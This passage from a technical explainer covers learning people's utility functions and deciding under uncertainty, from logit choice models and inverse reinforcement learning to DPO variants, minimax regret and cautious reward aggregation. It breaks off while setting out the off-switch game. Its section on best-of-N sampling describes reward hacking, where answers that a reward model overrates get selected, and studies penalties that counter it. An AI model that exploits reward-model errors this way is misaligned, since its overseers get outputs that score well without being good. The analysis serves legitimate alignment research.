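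Standard gambles over shared anchors also help. If the certain outcome has utility u and the lottery gives the best outcome with probability p, a person who follows the logit rule takes the certain outcome with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u − p])). For u = 0.6 and β = 5, this is 73 per cent when p is 0.4, 50 per cent when p is 0.6 and 27 per cent when p is 0.8. The value of p at which she is equally likely to choose either option equals u, and the steepness of the curve there gives β.

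### Decisions under uncertainty

Ordinary decisions sometimes work like standard gambles. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about a person's preferences than decisions made with full information. Many methods for learning from behaviour at the time assumed that the person could see the whole situation. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so letting that traveller through reveals nothing about the decision-maker's values. If the traveller instead has some symptoms and no test, the decision depends on how much the decision-maker values public health relative to free movement.

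Their model covers yes-or-no decisions in which one answer is correct but the decision maker may not know which. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. The doctor minimises the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor whose threshold is 10 per cent must therefore think a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

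The observer has to find this threshold, and only cases near it help. To estimate c within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is the density of cases around the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions locate c within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. When every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

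The result can also hold for doctors who are systematically imperfect. A doctor in a hurry may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the formula still works if it uses the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor looked at, the estimate requires further assumptions and many more decisions. The number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

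Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that people minimise expected loss. If a doctor overestimates the risk of a heart attack, the observer will overestimate how much she fears missing one. The threshold also shows only how bad one error is relative to the other. Two doctors with the same threshold may care about their patients to very different degrees, so uncertain decisions alone don't put different people's utilities on a common scale.

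### From many people's choices to a population

Mixed logit models combine the logit rule with a population distribution. Each person has a vector of weights w on the attributes of the options, and a density p(w) describes how the weights vary. The share of people who choose option i is

P(i) = ∫ [exp(w·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·xⱼ)] p(w) dw

where xᵢ lists the attributes of option i. Analysts usually leave β out of the formula, so the weights contain it. Someone whose weights are all twice as large may care twice as much or make half as much noise. Dividing by the weight on price removes β. If one traveller's weights are −0.06 per minute and −0.3 per dollar, and another's are −0.02 and −0.1, both would pay 20 cents to save a minute. This puts them on the money scale, with the assumptions about the value of a dollar that it requires.

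Averaging over weights also partly corrects a fault of the plain logit rule, which keeps the ratio between the shares of two options fixed regardless of what other options are available. With β = 5, and every patient assigned the mean weights for her type, 37 per cent of patients choose the aggressive treatment. If another hospital then offers an identical copy of the gentle treatment, the aggressive share should stay at 37 per cent, but a single logit model fitted to the original shares predicts a fall to 23 per cent. The mixture of two types predicts 32 per cent, because most patients who choose the copy would otherwise have chosen the original gentle treatment.

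In a random utility model, people maximise a utility that has a random part. According to *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model as closely as one is likely to need. The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but not that a given data set is enough to find it.

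One choice per person may not be enough to identify the distribution of utility functions. Suppose each patient chooses once and 37 per cent choose the aggressive treatment. There may be two types of patient with different preferences, or a single type in which everyone slightly prefers the gentle treatment but often chooses against that preference. Two independent choices per patient distinguish these explanations, because 28 per cent of patients would choose the aggressive treatment both times if there were two types, but only 14 per cent would if there were one. Varying the options can also help, but only if the analyst knows how the options' attributes affect utility.

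To fit the distribution by simulated maximum likelihood, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the parameters of p(w), such as its means and covariances.
2. Draw many weight vectors from it.
3. For each person, calculate the probability of her whole series of choices under each draw, then average over the draws.
4. Multiply these averages across people and adjust the parameters to raise the product.

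In step 3, each draw has to apply to all of a person's choices. Using a new draw for each choice would predict that 14 per cent of patients choose the aggressive treatment twice, and would ignore the evidence that tastes differ between people.

Hierarchical Bayes adds a prior on the parameters of p(w). It alternates between sampling each person's weights, given her choices and the current population parameters, and sampling the population parameters, given everyone's weights. This resembles the EM procedure for stated utilities, but it needs sampling because the logit rule leaves no exact formula for a person's posterior. It produces a population distribution, a posterior for each person, and a measure of how uncertain both are. In the example population, a patient's posterior probability of belonging to the longer-life type is 96 per cent after two aggressive choices.

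### Behaviour over time

Many decisions are steps towards a later outcome, and the person usually doesn't know exactly what each step will lead to. *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001), by Chajewska, Koller and Dirk Ormoneit, addresses this case. Its central idea, as Hansen, Lok and Poulsen describe it in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (2005), is that each action a rational person takes must have at least as high an expected utility as every alternative. Each observed decision therefore gives a set of inequalities that rule out some utility functions.

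For example, an aggressive treatment might work with probability 0.6 and otherwise give neither a longer life nor any comfort. Its expected utility is 0.6w, and the gentle treatment's is 1 − w. If a patient accepts the aggressive treatment, her w must be at least 0.625. If she would refuse it at a success probability of 0.4, her w is at most 0.714. Restricting the prior to this range gives the posterior.

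The inequalities are correct only if the probabilities in them match what the person believed. If the patient believed that the treatment had a 90 per cent chance of working, her acceptance shows only that w is at least 0.53. The inequalities also assume that people make no mistakes, so two inconsistent decisions can rule out every utility function. Hansen and colleagues allow for people whose tastes change over time and include rules for handling inconsistent decisions. The logit rule instead assigns a low probability, rather than zero, to a decision that looks like a mistake.

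*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies a form of the logit rule to long sequences of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The person moves between states, each with a reward, and her actions affect which state comes next. Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward she can expect under reward function R if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*), where α plays the role of β.

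Using Q* prevents the agent from mistaking a means for an end. Suppose a patient accepts a painful test with a reward of −1 because it gives her access to a treatment in the next period. An agent that considered only the immediate reward would conclude that she liked the test. If the treatment's reward is equally likely to be 3 or 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9, the test is worth either −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 or −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55, compared with 0 for declining a one-time offer. With α = 2, her acceptance raises the probability of the larger reward from 0.50 to 0.79.

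Behaviour often fits several quite different reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which someone keeps returning to one state. The reward may be in that state, or in either of two others that she has a 30 per cent chance of reaching from it. A posterior over reward functions can keep all three explanations. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the person's behaviour is optimal and completely known, an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell finds the peak of this posterior under a particular prior. When the posterior has several peaks, the highest one can be a poor summary of it.

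The prior can express what the analyst knows about the problem. If most states hardly matter, a Gaussian or Laplace prior keeps their rewards close to zero. If a few goals matter a lot, a Beta prior that favours both ends of the range suits better. A prior can also link the rewards of similar states. In an adventure game, for example, two states that differ only in whether a door is locked should have similar rewards once the player has the treasure.

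The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function on a grid, then repeatedly picks a neighbouring one and moves to it with a probability that depends on how their posterior densities compare. PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current reward function, checks whether it is still the best after each small change, and updates it if necessary, because working out the best policy from scratch at every step would be slow.

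They prove that this sampling is fast for a uniform prior if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They don't consider this a real restriction, because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the best policy. However, the likelihood depends on α times the reward, so dividing the rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing α by 100, which means treating the person as a hundred times noisier. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee fast sampling for a reliable person in a large problem.

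In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. One of the two simulated agents observed was still learning when its behaviour was recorded, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither followed the assumed response model exactly. This is some evidence that the method tolerates imperfect behaviour, though it may tolerate human errors less well.

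### Preference strength in language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a human annotator has marked the one they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, applies the logit rule to these choices. It defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. It uses the same β for every comparison, often 0.1.

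MixDPO replaces the fixed β with a distribution that it learns while training the model. For each comparison, it averages the logit probability over values of β from a LogNormal or a Gamma distribution, which both allow only positive values. Imai and colleagues tested it with two small models and three data sets. PRISM contains the judgements of more than 1,500 people, Community Alignment covers several cultures, and Anthropic HH is about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of a version without preference training.

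| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

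The LogNormal version did better than DPO every time, though only its gain with Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The Gamma version had the largest gains and the largest losses.

The learned distribution describes differences in how strongly people hold preferences, not in what they prefer, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. Since β is always positive, the model assumes that everyone ranks any two answers the same way and that some people follow this ranking more consistently than others. To reproduce the 37 per cent of patients who choose the aggressive treatment, it would have to make the gentle one better for everybody. MixDPO also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it doesn't use the fact that several comparisons came from one person.

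Imai and colleagues interpret the variance of β as a measure of how much preferences vary within a data set. The variance fell most on Anthropic HH, which they had expected to be the most uniform. But the mean of β fell there too, and doubling the model's rewards while halving β divides the variance by four without changing the training objective or how much people differ. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on the scale of β.

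### Inferring a new person's reward from a few comparisons

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, model differences in what people want by giving each type of person their own weights on a shared list of features. They train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on comparisons from many types. Given a few comparisons from a new person, it predicts that person's next choice without further training.

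Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer transformer can remain wrong about some people however many of their choices it receives. The network averages those choices and decodes the average with a fixed linear rule. The average levels off as preferences become stronger, and no single linear rule can undo this for everyone. For example, a person makes the better choice 98 per cent of the time when the utility difference is 4, and almost always when it is 8.

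This limit comes from the network the paper analyses, although the paper describes it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. Under the paper's own response model, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's weights from enough varied choices.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In their model, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two boundaries, and people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. If choices are scored as +1 or −1, the average score divided by the average response time is exactly twice the utility difference. Raising the difference from 4 to 8 hardly changes the choices but roughly halves the average time.

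In a simulation, the weights of the training types came from a mixture of two Gaussians, and the weights of a new type came from a third Gaussian. Using choices alone, GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 92.5 per cent of choices correctly for people like those in training and 69.4 per cent for the new type. When it also used response times, it predicted 90.5 per cent correctly for people like those in training and 87.5 per cent for the new type. This was a favourable test, because the simulated times followed the assumed model and came from several people of each type, which let the researchers average out some of the noise.

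The improvement was smaller with real people. In an earlier experiment, 42 participants had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. For participants held out of training, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent when the model had 16 comparisons. With only four comparisons, accuracy rose from 58.1 to 60.5 per cent, not far above guessing.

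Response times don't determine the scale of a person's utility function either. A cautious person waits for more evidence, so she chooses more consistently but takes longer. Doubling the amount of evidence she requires makes her preferences look twice as strong when estimated from her choices alone, and half as strong when estimated from the ratio of her consistency to her response time. An analyst who combines both kinds of data could estimate her caution separately, but would still have to assume that the random fluctuations in evidence are the same size in everyone.

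### How much users must differ

Personalisation is worthwhile only if people differ, and a model also needs those differences to learn which features matter. Suppose a model has to learn how each treatment scores for length and comfort, and all its data come from patients with w = 0.3. Their choices reveal only the combination 0.3 × length + 0.7 × comfort. If this equals 0.5 for some treatment, the treatment may score 0.5 on both attributes, or 1 for length and 0.29 for comfort. A patient with w = 0.8 would value it at 0.50 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. Data from both groups of patients would determine the two scores.

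*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a general condition. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features that the system has to learn. The users' weight vectors must together cover every direction in which a change to the features could alter the best response for someone. With ten features, ten users with linearly independent weight vectors are enough, but a thousand users with proportional weights are not.

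The measure of success is regret, the total utility users lose because the system recommends something other than their best response. Kang proves that if the condition holds, a simple system that keeps refitting its model and favouring the responses that look best will keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret for any system in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. In simulations with ten users and 400,000 interactions, mistakes were common at first and then rare, as the theorem predicts.

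It is less certain that diversity is necessary than that it is sufficient. Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats all others by a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). Under these assumptions, two models that give every user almost the same scores must recommend the same responses, which seems to rule out the failure that the lower bound describes. Kang's theorem on learning from a fixed data set gives a similarly fast rate under these assumptions, without requiring diversity.

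The condition is still a useful check on data. An analyst can estimate the users' weight vectors and look for directions in which all of them are close to zero. The system will have learned little about those directions, and its predictions will be least reliable for a new user who cares about them.

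## Choosing an action when the utility function is uncertain

When an agent has a distribution over someone's utility function and must make a single decision with nothing more to learn, it needs only the mean utility of each outcome from that distribution.

### Why the means are enough

The expected expected utility of a decision d averages over outcomes s and over candidate utility functions u. The order of the two averages makes no difference, so we can average over the functions first:

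EEU(d) = Σ P(u) × [Σ P(s | d) × u(s)] = Σ P(s | d) × [Σ P(u) × u(s)] = Σ P(s | d) × ū(s)

Here ū(s) is the mean utility of outcome s. The last expression is the expected utility for a person whose utility function is known to be ū, so any method for solving decision problems with known utilities also works here. For prenatal testing, Chajewska and colleagues give each outcome its mean utility and work backwards through a tree of decisions and chance events. They average the branches at each chance event and keep the best branch at each decision. The spread and correlations of the utilities do not affect the result.

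The derivation assumes that all the utility functions share a scale and that P(s | d) is the same whatever the person wants. The second assumption can fail. Suppose a gruelling treatment works only for patients who complete it, and that success is worth w and failure 0. Seventy per cent of patients mostly want comfort; for them w is 0.3, and half complete the treatment. The other 30 per cent mostly want a longer life; for them w is 0.8, and 90 per cent complete it. The average utility is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.32. Multiplying the average completion rate of 62 per cent by the mean w of 0.45 gives only 0.28, because the patients who value success most are also the most likely to achieve it. The same problem arises when the person makes a later decision herself, such as whether to end a pregnancy after a test result.

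The agent also has to average utilities, which is not always the same as averaging parameters. Suppose a person's utility for money is (x/100)ʳ, and r is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. The mean utility of 36 dollars is then 0.48, so the agent should prefer it to a 47 per cent chance of 100 dollars, which has a utility of 0.47. If the agent used the average exponent of 0.75 instead, the utility of 36 dollars would be 0.465, and it would wrongly take the gamble. The two calculations agree when utility is linear in the parameters, as it is for the factored functions in earlier sections.

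When the agent can learn between actions, comparing their mean utilities is not enough to choose one, because an action may be worth taking for the information it provides.

### Three treatments

The seriously ill patient from earlier sections could have the aggressive treatment, with utility w, or the gentle one, with utility 1 − w. Suppose she could also have a moderate treatment that scores 0.58 for both length of life and comfort, so its utility is 0.58 whatever her weight w is.

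| | Aggressive | Gentle | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient who mostly wants comfort (w = 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Typical patient who mostly wants a longer life (w = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Average under the prior (mean w = 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Average after she states 0.6 (mean w = 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Under the prior, the agent recommends the moderate treatment, although a typical patient of either type would prefer a different one. An agent that planned only for the more common type would recommend the gentle treatment, which is worth 0.20 to a typical patient of the other type. After the patient states a weight of 0.6, the agent recommends the aggressive treatment by a margin of 0.02 in expected utility.

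Since the candidate functions share their best and worst outcomes, this margin is equivalent to raising her chance of the best outcome by two percentage points. But there is a 41 per cent probability that her true w is below 0.58, in which case one of the other two treatments would suit her better. The means identify the best recommendation but don't show how likely it is to be wrong, or how much worse off she would be if it were.

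### Expected loss

The expected loss of a decision answers the second of these questions. For each candidate utility function, the agent takes the expected utility of the best decision under that function and subtracts the expected utility of the decision it recommends. It then averages the differences:

Loss(d) = Σ P(u) × [max EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)]

where the maximum is over all available decisions d′. For the moderate treatment under the prior, a typical patient who wants comfort loses 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, and a typical patient who wants a longer life loses 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The average is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.15. Including the spread of weights within each type raises it only slightly, to 0.154. After the patient's answer, the expected loss of the aggressive treatment is 0.06.

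The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on d, so the decision with the lowest expected loss always has the highest average utility. Calculating the loss therefore never changes which decision the agent recommends, but it can change whether the agent should make a recommendation yet. If the agent knew w was exactly 0.45, it would recommend the moderate treatment with the same average utility of 0.58 but an expected loss of zero. With the actual prior, perfect knowledge of her preferences would be worth 0.154, and no series of questions can be worth more. The agent needs the rest of the distribution to calculate this value, choose questions, decide when to hand the choice back to the patient, and apply any rule more cautious than averaging.

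An exact calculation needs the region of utility functions in which each decision is best, which is impractical when there are many possible strategies. Chajewska and colleagues estimate the loss by sampling:

1. Draw a utility function from the current distribution.
2. Solve the decision problem as if that function were correct.
3. Subtract the expected utility of the recommended decision, under the same function, from that of the solution.
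4. Repeat, and average the differences.

Here are five draws from the patient's prior, with the moderate treatment as the recommendation:

| Sampled w | Best treatment | Its utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Gentle | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.28 | Gentle | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 0.36 | Gentle | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.44 | Moderate | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.83 | Aggressive | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The average loss is 0.13. Chajewska and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to calculate how many draws are enough to estimate it. If no loss exceeds M, the variance of the loss is at most M²/4, so M²/(4δε²) draws put the estimated average within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. In this example M is 0.42, and about 2,200 draws are enough to come within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is very conservative, since the standard error after 100 draws is already about 0.01.

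In the test on the prenatal data, the predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the agent was more likely to ask too many questions than too few. The error could also go the other way, because the predicted loss is calculated from the same distribution as the recommendation. If that distribution were concentrated on the wrong utility functions, the predicted loss would be small even for a bad decision.

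Expected loss also depends on which options are available. If the hospital doesn't offer the gentle treatment, the expected loss of the moderate one falls from 0.154 to 0.066, even though the agent has learned nothing more about the patient. A low expected loss for one set of treatments therefore doesn't guarantee a low one for another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* considers feasible policies that may change as donor supply and clinical practice change. Its method uses questions about hypothetical results of an allocation system, including results that no current policy can achieve, so that the learned utility function can be applied to later sets of policies.

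### Maximin and minimax regret

An agent can sometimes say which utility functions are possible but has no good basis for assigning them probabilities. It can still discard any option that another option beats under every candidate function. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes choosing among the remaining options as the fundamentally hard part, and compares averaging with two rules that need no probabilities.

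Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, ranks each option by its lowest value under any candidate function. Minimax regret ranks each option by its greatest regret, where regret is the difference in value between that option and the best one available under the same function. The two rules lead to different bookings in the flight example.

| Dollars | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
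|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 350 | 200 | 300 |
| Regret if u1 is true | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Regret if u2 is true | 300 | 0 | 50 |
| Greatest regret | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The agent books A under maximin and C under minimax regret. Averaging the utilities with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 also leads to C, so if those probabilities are right, maximin costs the customer 40 dollars on average. Maximin protects her against a flight worth only 300 dollars, but it doesn't take into account the 250 dollars she would give up by not taking C if u2 is true.

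Maximin also requires the utility functions to share a zero as well as a unit. Subtracting 100 dollars from every value of u2 doesn't change the preferences u2 describes, the regret of any option, or the ranking of the averages. But it lowers the minimum value of A to 250, so a maximin agent would now book C. Maximin is most defensible when zero marks a meaningful level, such as the level below which a person can't pay the rent, and when falling below it would be far worse than missing a better option.

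A maximin agent can prefer to book at random. Choosing A with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7 gives an expected value of 386 dollars under both functions, while A alone gives only 350 in the worst case. An agent that averages can never gain by randomising, because a lottery over options can't have a higher average than the best option.

The case for minimax regret is that it limits how badly the agent can serve the person. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that reasonable priors over many people's utility functions are hard to build and awkward to compute with, while upper and lower bounds on a utility are easier to get. They also report that some clients of automated procurement systems disliked recommendations that were good only on average and wanted a guarantee about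 how much money they might be forgoing. An action's greatest regret provides that guarantee and is also an upper limit on its expected loss, whatever probabilities are assigned to the candidate utility functions. For flight C, the limit is 100 dollars and the expected loss is 80. The guarantee and the limit hold only if the person's true utility function is among the candidates.

The calculation is manageable because expected utility is linear in the utilities. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compares the decisions in pairs. For each pair, a linear program finds the utility function, among those consistent with the person's answers, under which the first decision does worst relative to the second. If the answers give only a separate lower and upper bound on each outcome's utility, this function can be written down directly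 by giving every outcome that is more likely under the second decision its upper bound and every outcome that is less likely its lower bound.

Suppose treatment X gives a full recovery with probability 0.6 and otherwise none. Treatment Y gives a full recovery with probability 0.2, a partial one with probability 0.7 and none with probability 0.1. Full recovery has utility 1, no recovery has utility 0, and the patient's answers place the utility of a partial recovery between 0.5 and 0.8. X has an expected utility of 0.6, and Y has one between 0.55 and 0.76. The greatest regret is 0.16 for X and 0.05 for Y, so the agent recommends Y without needing to know the exact utility of a partial recovery.

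Comparing every pair of products is impractical when there are millions of them. Boutilier and colleagues use factored utility functions, for which the regret between two products is the sum of separate regrets for each group of attributes, provided each parameter has its own bounds. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) extends the method to parameters that people can meaningfully answer questions about, but this makes the optimisation problems harder. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to sequences of actions, where the rewards and the effects of actions may take any of several forms.

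Dropping the probabilities makes the decision depend heavily on where the analyst sets the bounds. The patient stated a weight of 0.6, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Gaussian noise leaves every weight possible, so the analyst has to cut off the range somewhere. A cutoff at two standard deviations leaves weights from 0.4 to 0.8, for which the greatest regret is 0.20 for the aggressive treatment and 0.22 for the moderate one. A cutoff at three leaves weights from 0.3 to 0.9, and the greatest regrets become 0.40 and 0.32. The recommendation changes from aggressive to moderate because of weights that the analyst considers very improbable. Averaging over the posterior avoids this sensitivity because improbable weights have little influence on the mean.

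Another objection, which Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge, is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the travel agent finds a flight D that would be worth 650 dollars under u1 and nothing under u2. A's greatest regret stays at 300, but C's rises to 350 because C falls further short of the best flight under u1. The agent therefore switches from C to A, while D comes last with a greatest regret of 650. An agent that averages over the utility functions would still book C.

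Minimax regret is most useful when the agent has firm bounds on the utility function but can only guess at probabilities, and when someone will want a guarantee on worst-case regret. If a population database supports a reasonable prior, minimax regret ignores useful evidence about which utility functions are likely.

### Giving extra weight to the worst cases

Some rules keep the probabilities but give extra weight to the utility functions under which a decision does badly. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, score each policy by

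λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value in the worst cases)

The second average, the conditional value at risk, covers a chosen share of the distribution, such as the worst 5 per cent. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method is ordinary averaging when λ = 1 and comes close to maximin when λ = 0 and the share is very small.

Suppose the agent averages each flight's value over the worst half of its distribution. Flight A is worth 350 dollars with probability 0.4 and 400 with probability 0.6, so its worst half combines the 0.4 probability at 350 with 0.1 taken from the probability at 400. The average is (0.4 × 350 + 0.1 × 400) / 0.5 = 360. Flight C is worth 300 dollars throughout its worst half. If λ is 0.5, A scores 370 and C scores 360, so the agent books A.

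After the patient's answer, the aggressive treatment averages 0.36 over the worst tenth of the distribution, while the moderate one is always worth 0.58. The agent will recommend the aggressive treatment only if λ is above 0.92, so a little caution cancels its advantage of 0.02. Whether the patient should want that caution is debatable. Her utility function already expresses her attitude to gambles, and if the posterior is right, the moderate treatment is equivalent to a slightly lower chance of the best outcome. The stronger reasons for caution are that the posterior may be wrong, or that the numbers aren't utilities. If they are costs in dollars, for example, they don't reflect that a large loss hurts more than many small ones, and a penalty on bad cases can correct for this.

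Brown and colleagues try the rule on a machine that passes through four states as it ages. In each state the owner can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows with age. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and solved for the best policy. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, which counts only the worst 1 per cent, the policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

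Brown and colleagues' second test shows that a cautious agent's behavior depends on how "worst" is defined. The agent saw someone cross white cells on a grid and avoid red ones, then had to find its own way from a corner the person never visited. The red cells offered a shortcut, but the agent didn't know how bad they were. When policies were scored by their total reward, the cautious agent took a shortcut through red, because in some of the worst cases white cells were penalized too and a long route was bad. It avoided red completely when policies were scored by their reward minus the demonstrator's. Subtracting a baseline also means that the possible reward functions don't need a shared zero, since a constant added to any of them changes the policy's reward and the baseline equally.

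Caution has its own drawbacks, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy road. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) finds the best policy with a linear program, whereas optimising a single percentile of the distribution is NP-hard. The follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends the approach to problems with continuous states and actions.

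*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same measure with a different source of risk. The worst cases are the responses a language model might produce that score lowest on a single reward function. This protects against happening to produce a bad response, but not against an error in the reward function.

### Caution with learned reward functions

Errors in a learned reward function matter more when there are many options. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and each score contains an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. The winning answer's score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Increasing N makes it easier to find an answer that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

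Posterior means from a correct model wouldn't have this bias, because an unusual answer with little evidence behind it would get an estimate close to the prior average. Most reward models output a single score without this adjustment, so a penalty for uncertainty can partly correct the bias.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use such a penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score. The error is large for answers unlike those the network has seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, produces 512 candidates per question.

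| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell as the number of candidates grew. The penalty nearly eliminated the fall. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model, and the penalty helped mainly because it offset a misleading reward. The test used questions with known correct answers, so it gives only indirect evidence about uncertainty over what people want.

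Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which this reduces reward hacking and offers a theoretical explanation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

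cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The formula gives the lowest average reward that an adversary could produce by shifting probability towards bad cases, if the adversary is penalized for departing from the agent's distribution. As β grows, the penalty increases and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score that any of the models gives. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), which penalizes variance.

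With β = 1,000 dollars, flight C scores 409 and flight A scores 380. With β = 100, C scores 348 and A scores 377. The variance penalty is an approximation here, and a poor one when β is small. At β = 50 it gives C a score of 204 dollars, although C is worth at least 300 under both functions. Hahami and colleagues warn about this problem but recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

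The formula does not determine the value of β, which sets how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of a different penalty, one that keeps the trained model close to the original. They call this a principled default, but also say that the two numbers have different roles and that they equate them for simplicity. Their other derivation, which treats the reward as evidence about whether an answer is optimal, gives the formula with the opposite signs, so uncertainty raises an answer's reward. Averaging the usual training objective over the possible reward functions neither penalizes nor rewards uncertainty, because that objective is linear in the reward and so depends only on the mean reward, whatever the value of β.

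The reason to use a cautious reward is therefore that the distribution may be wrong, and the best correction depends on how it is wrong. If a few models in the ensemble overrate strange answers and the others don't, the scores for those answers will vary, and penalizing variance or taking the lowest score will reduce their reward. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same data, all their scores will reflect it, and no way of combining them will remove it.

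## Leaving the decision to the person

After the seriously ill patient stated a weight of 0.6, the agent favoured the aggressive treatment over the moderate one by only 0.02. It could choose the aggressive treatment for her, or propose it and let her switch to the moderate one. If she always picks the better of the two for herself, average utility rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

### The off-switch game

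*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of choice for a robot that a person can switch off. Let U be the person's utility for some action, with doing nothing set at 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options.

| Agent's move | Utility if the person would allow the action | Utility if the person would stop it |
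|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

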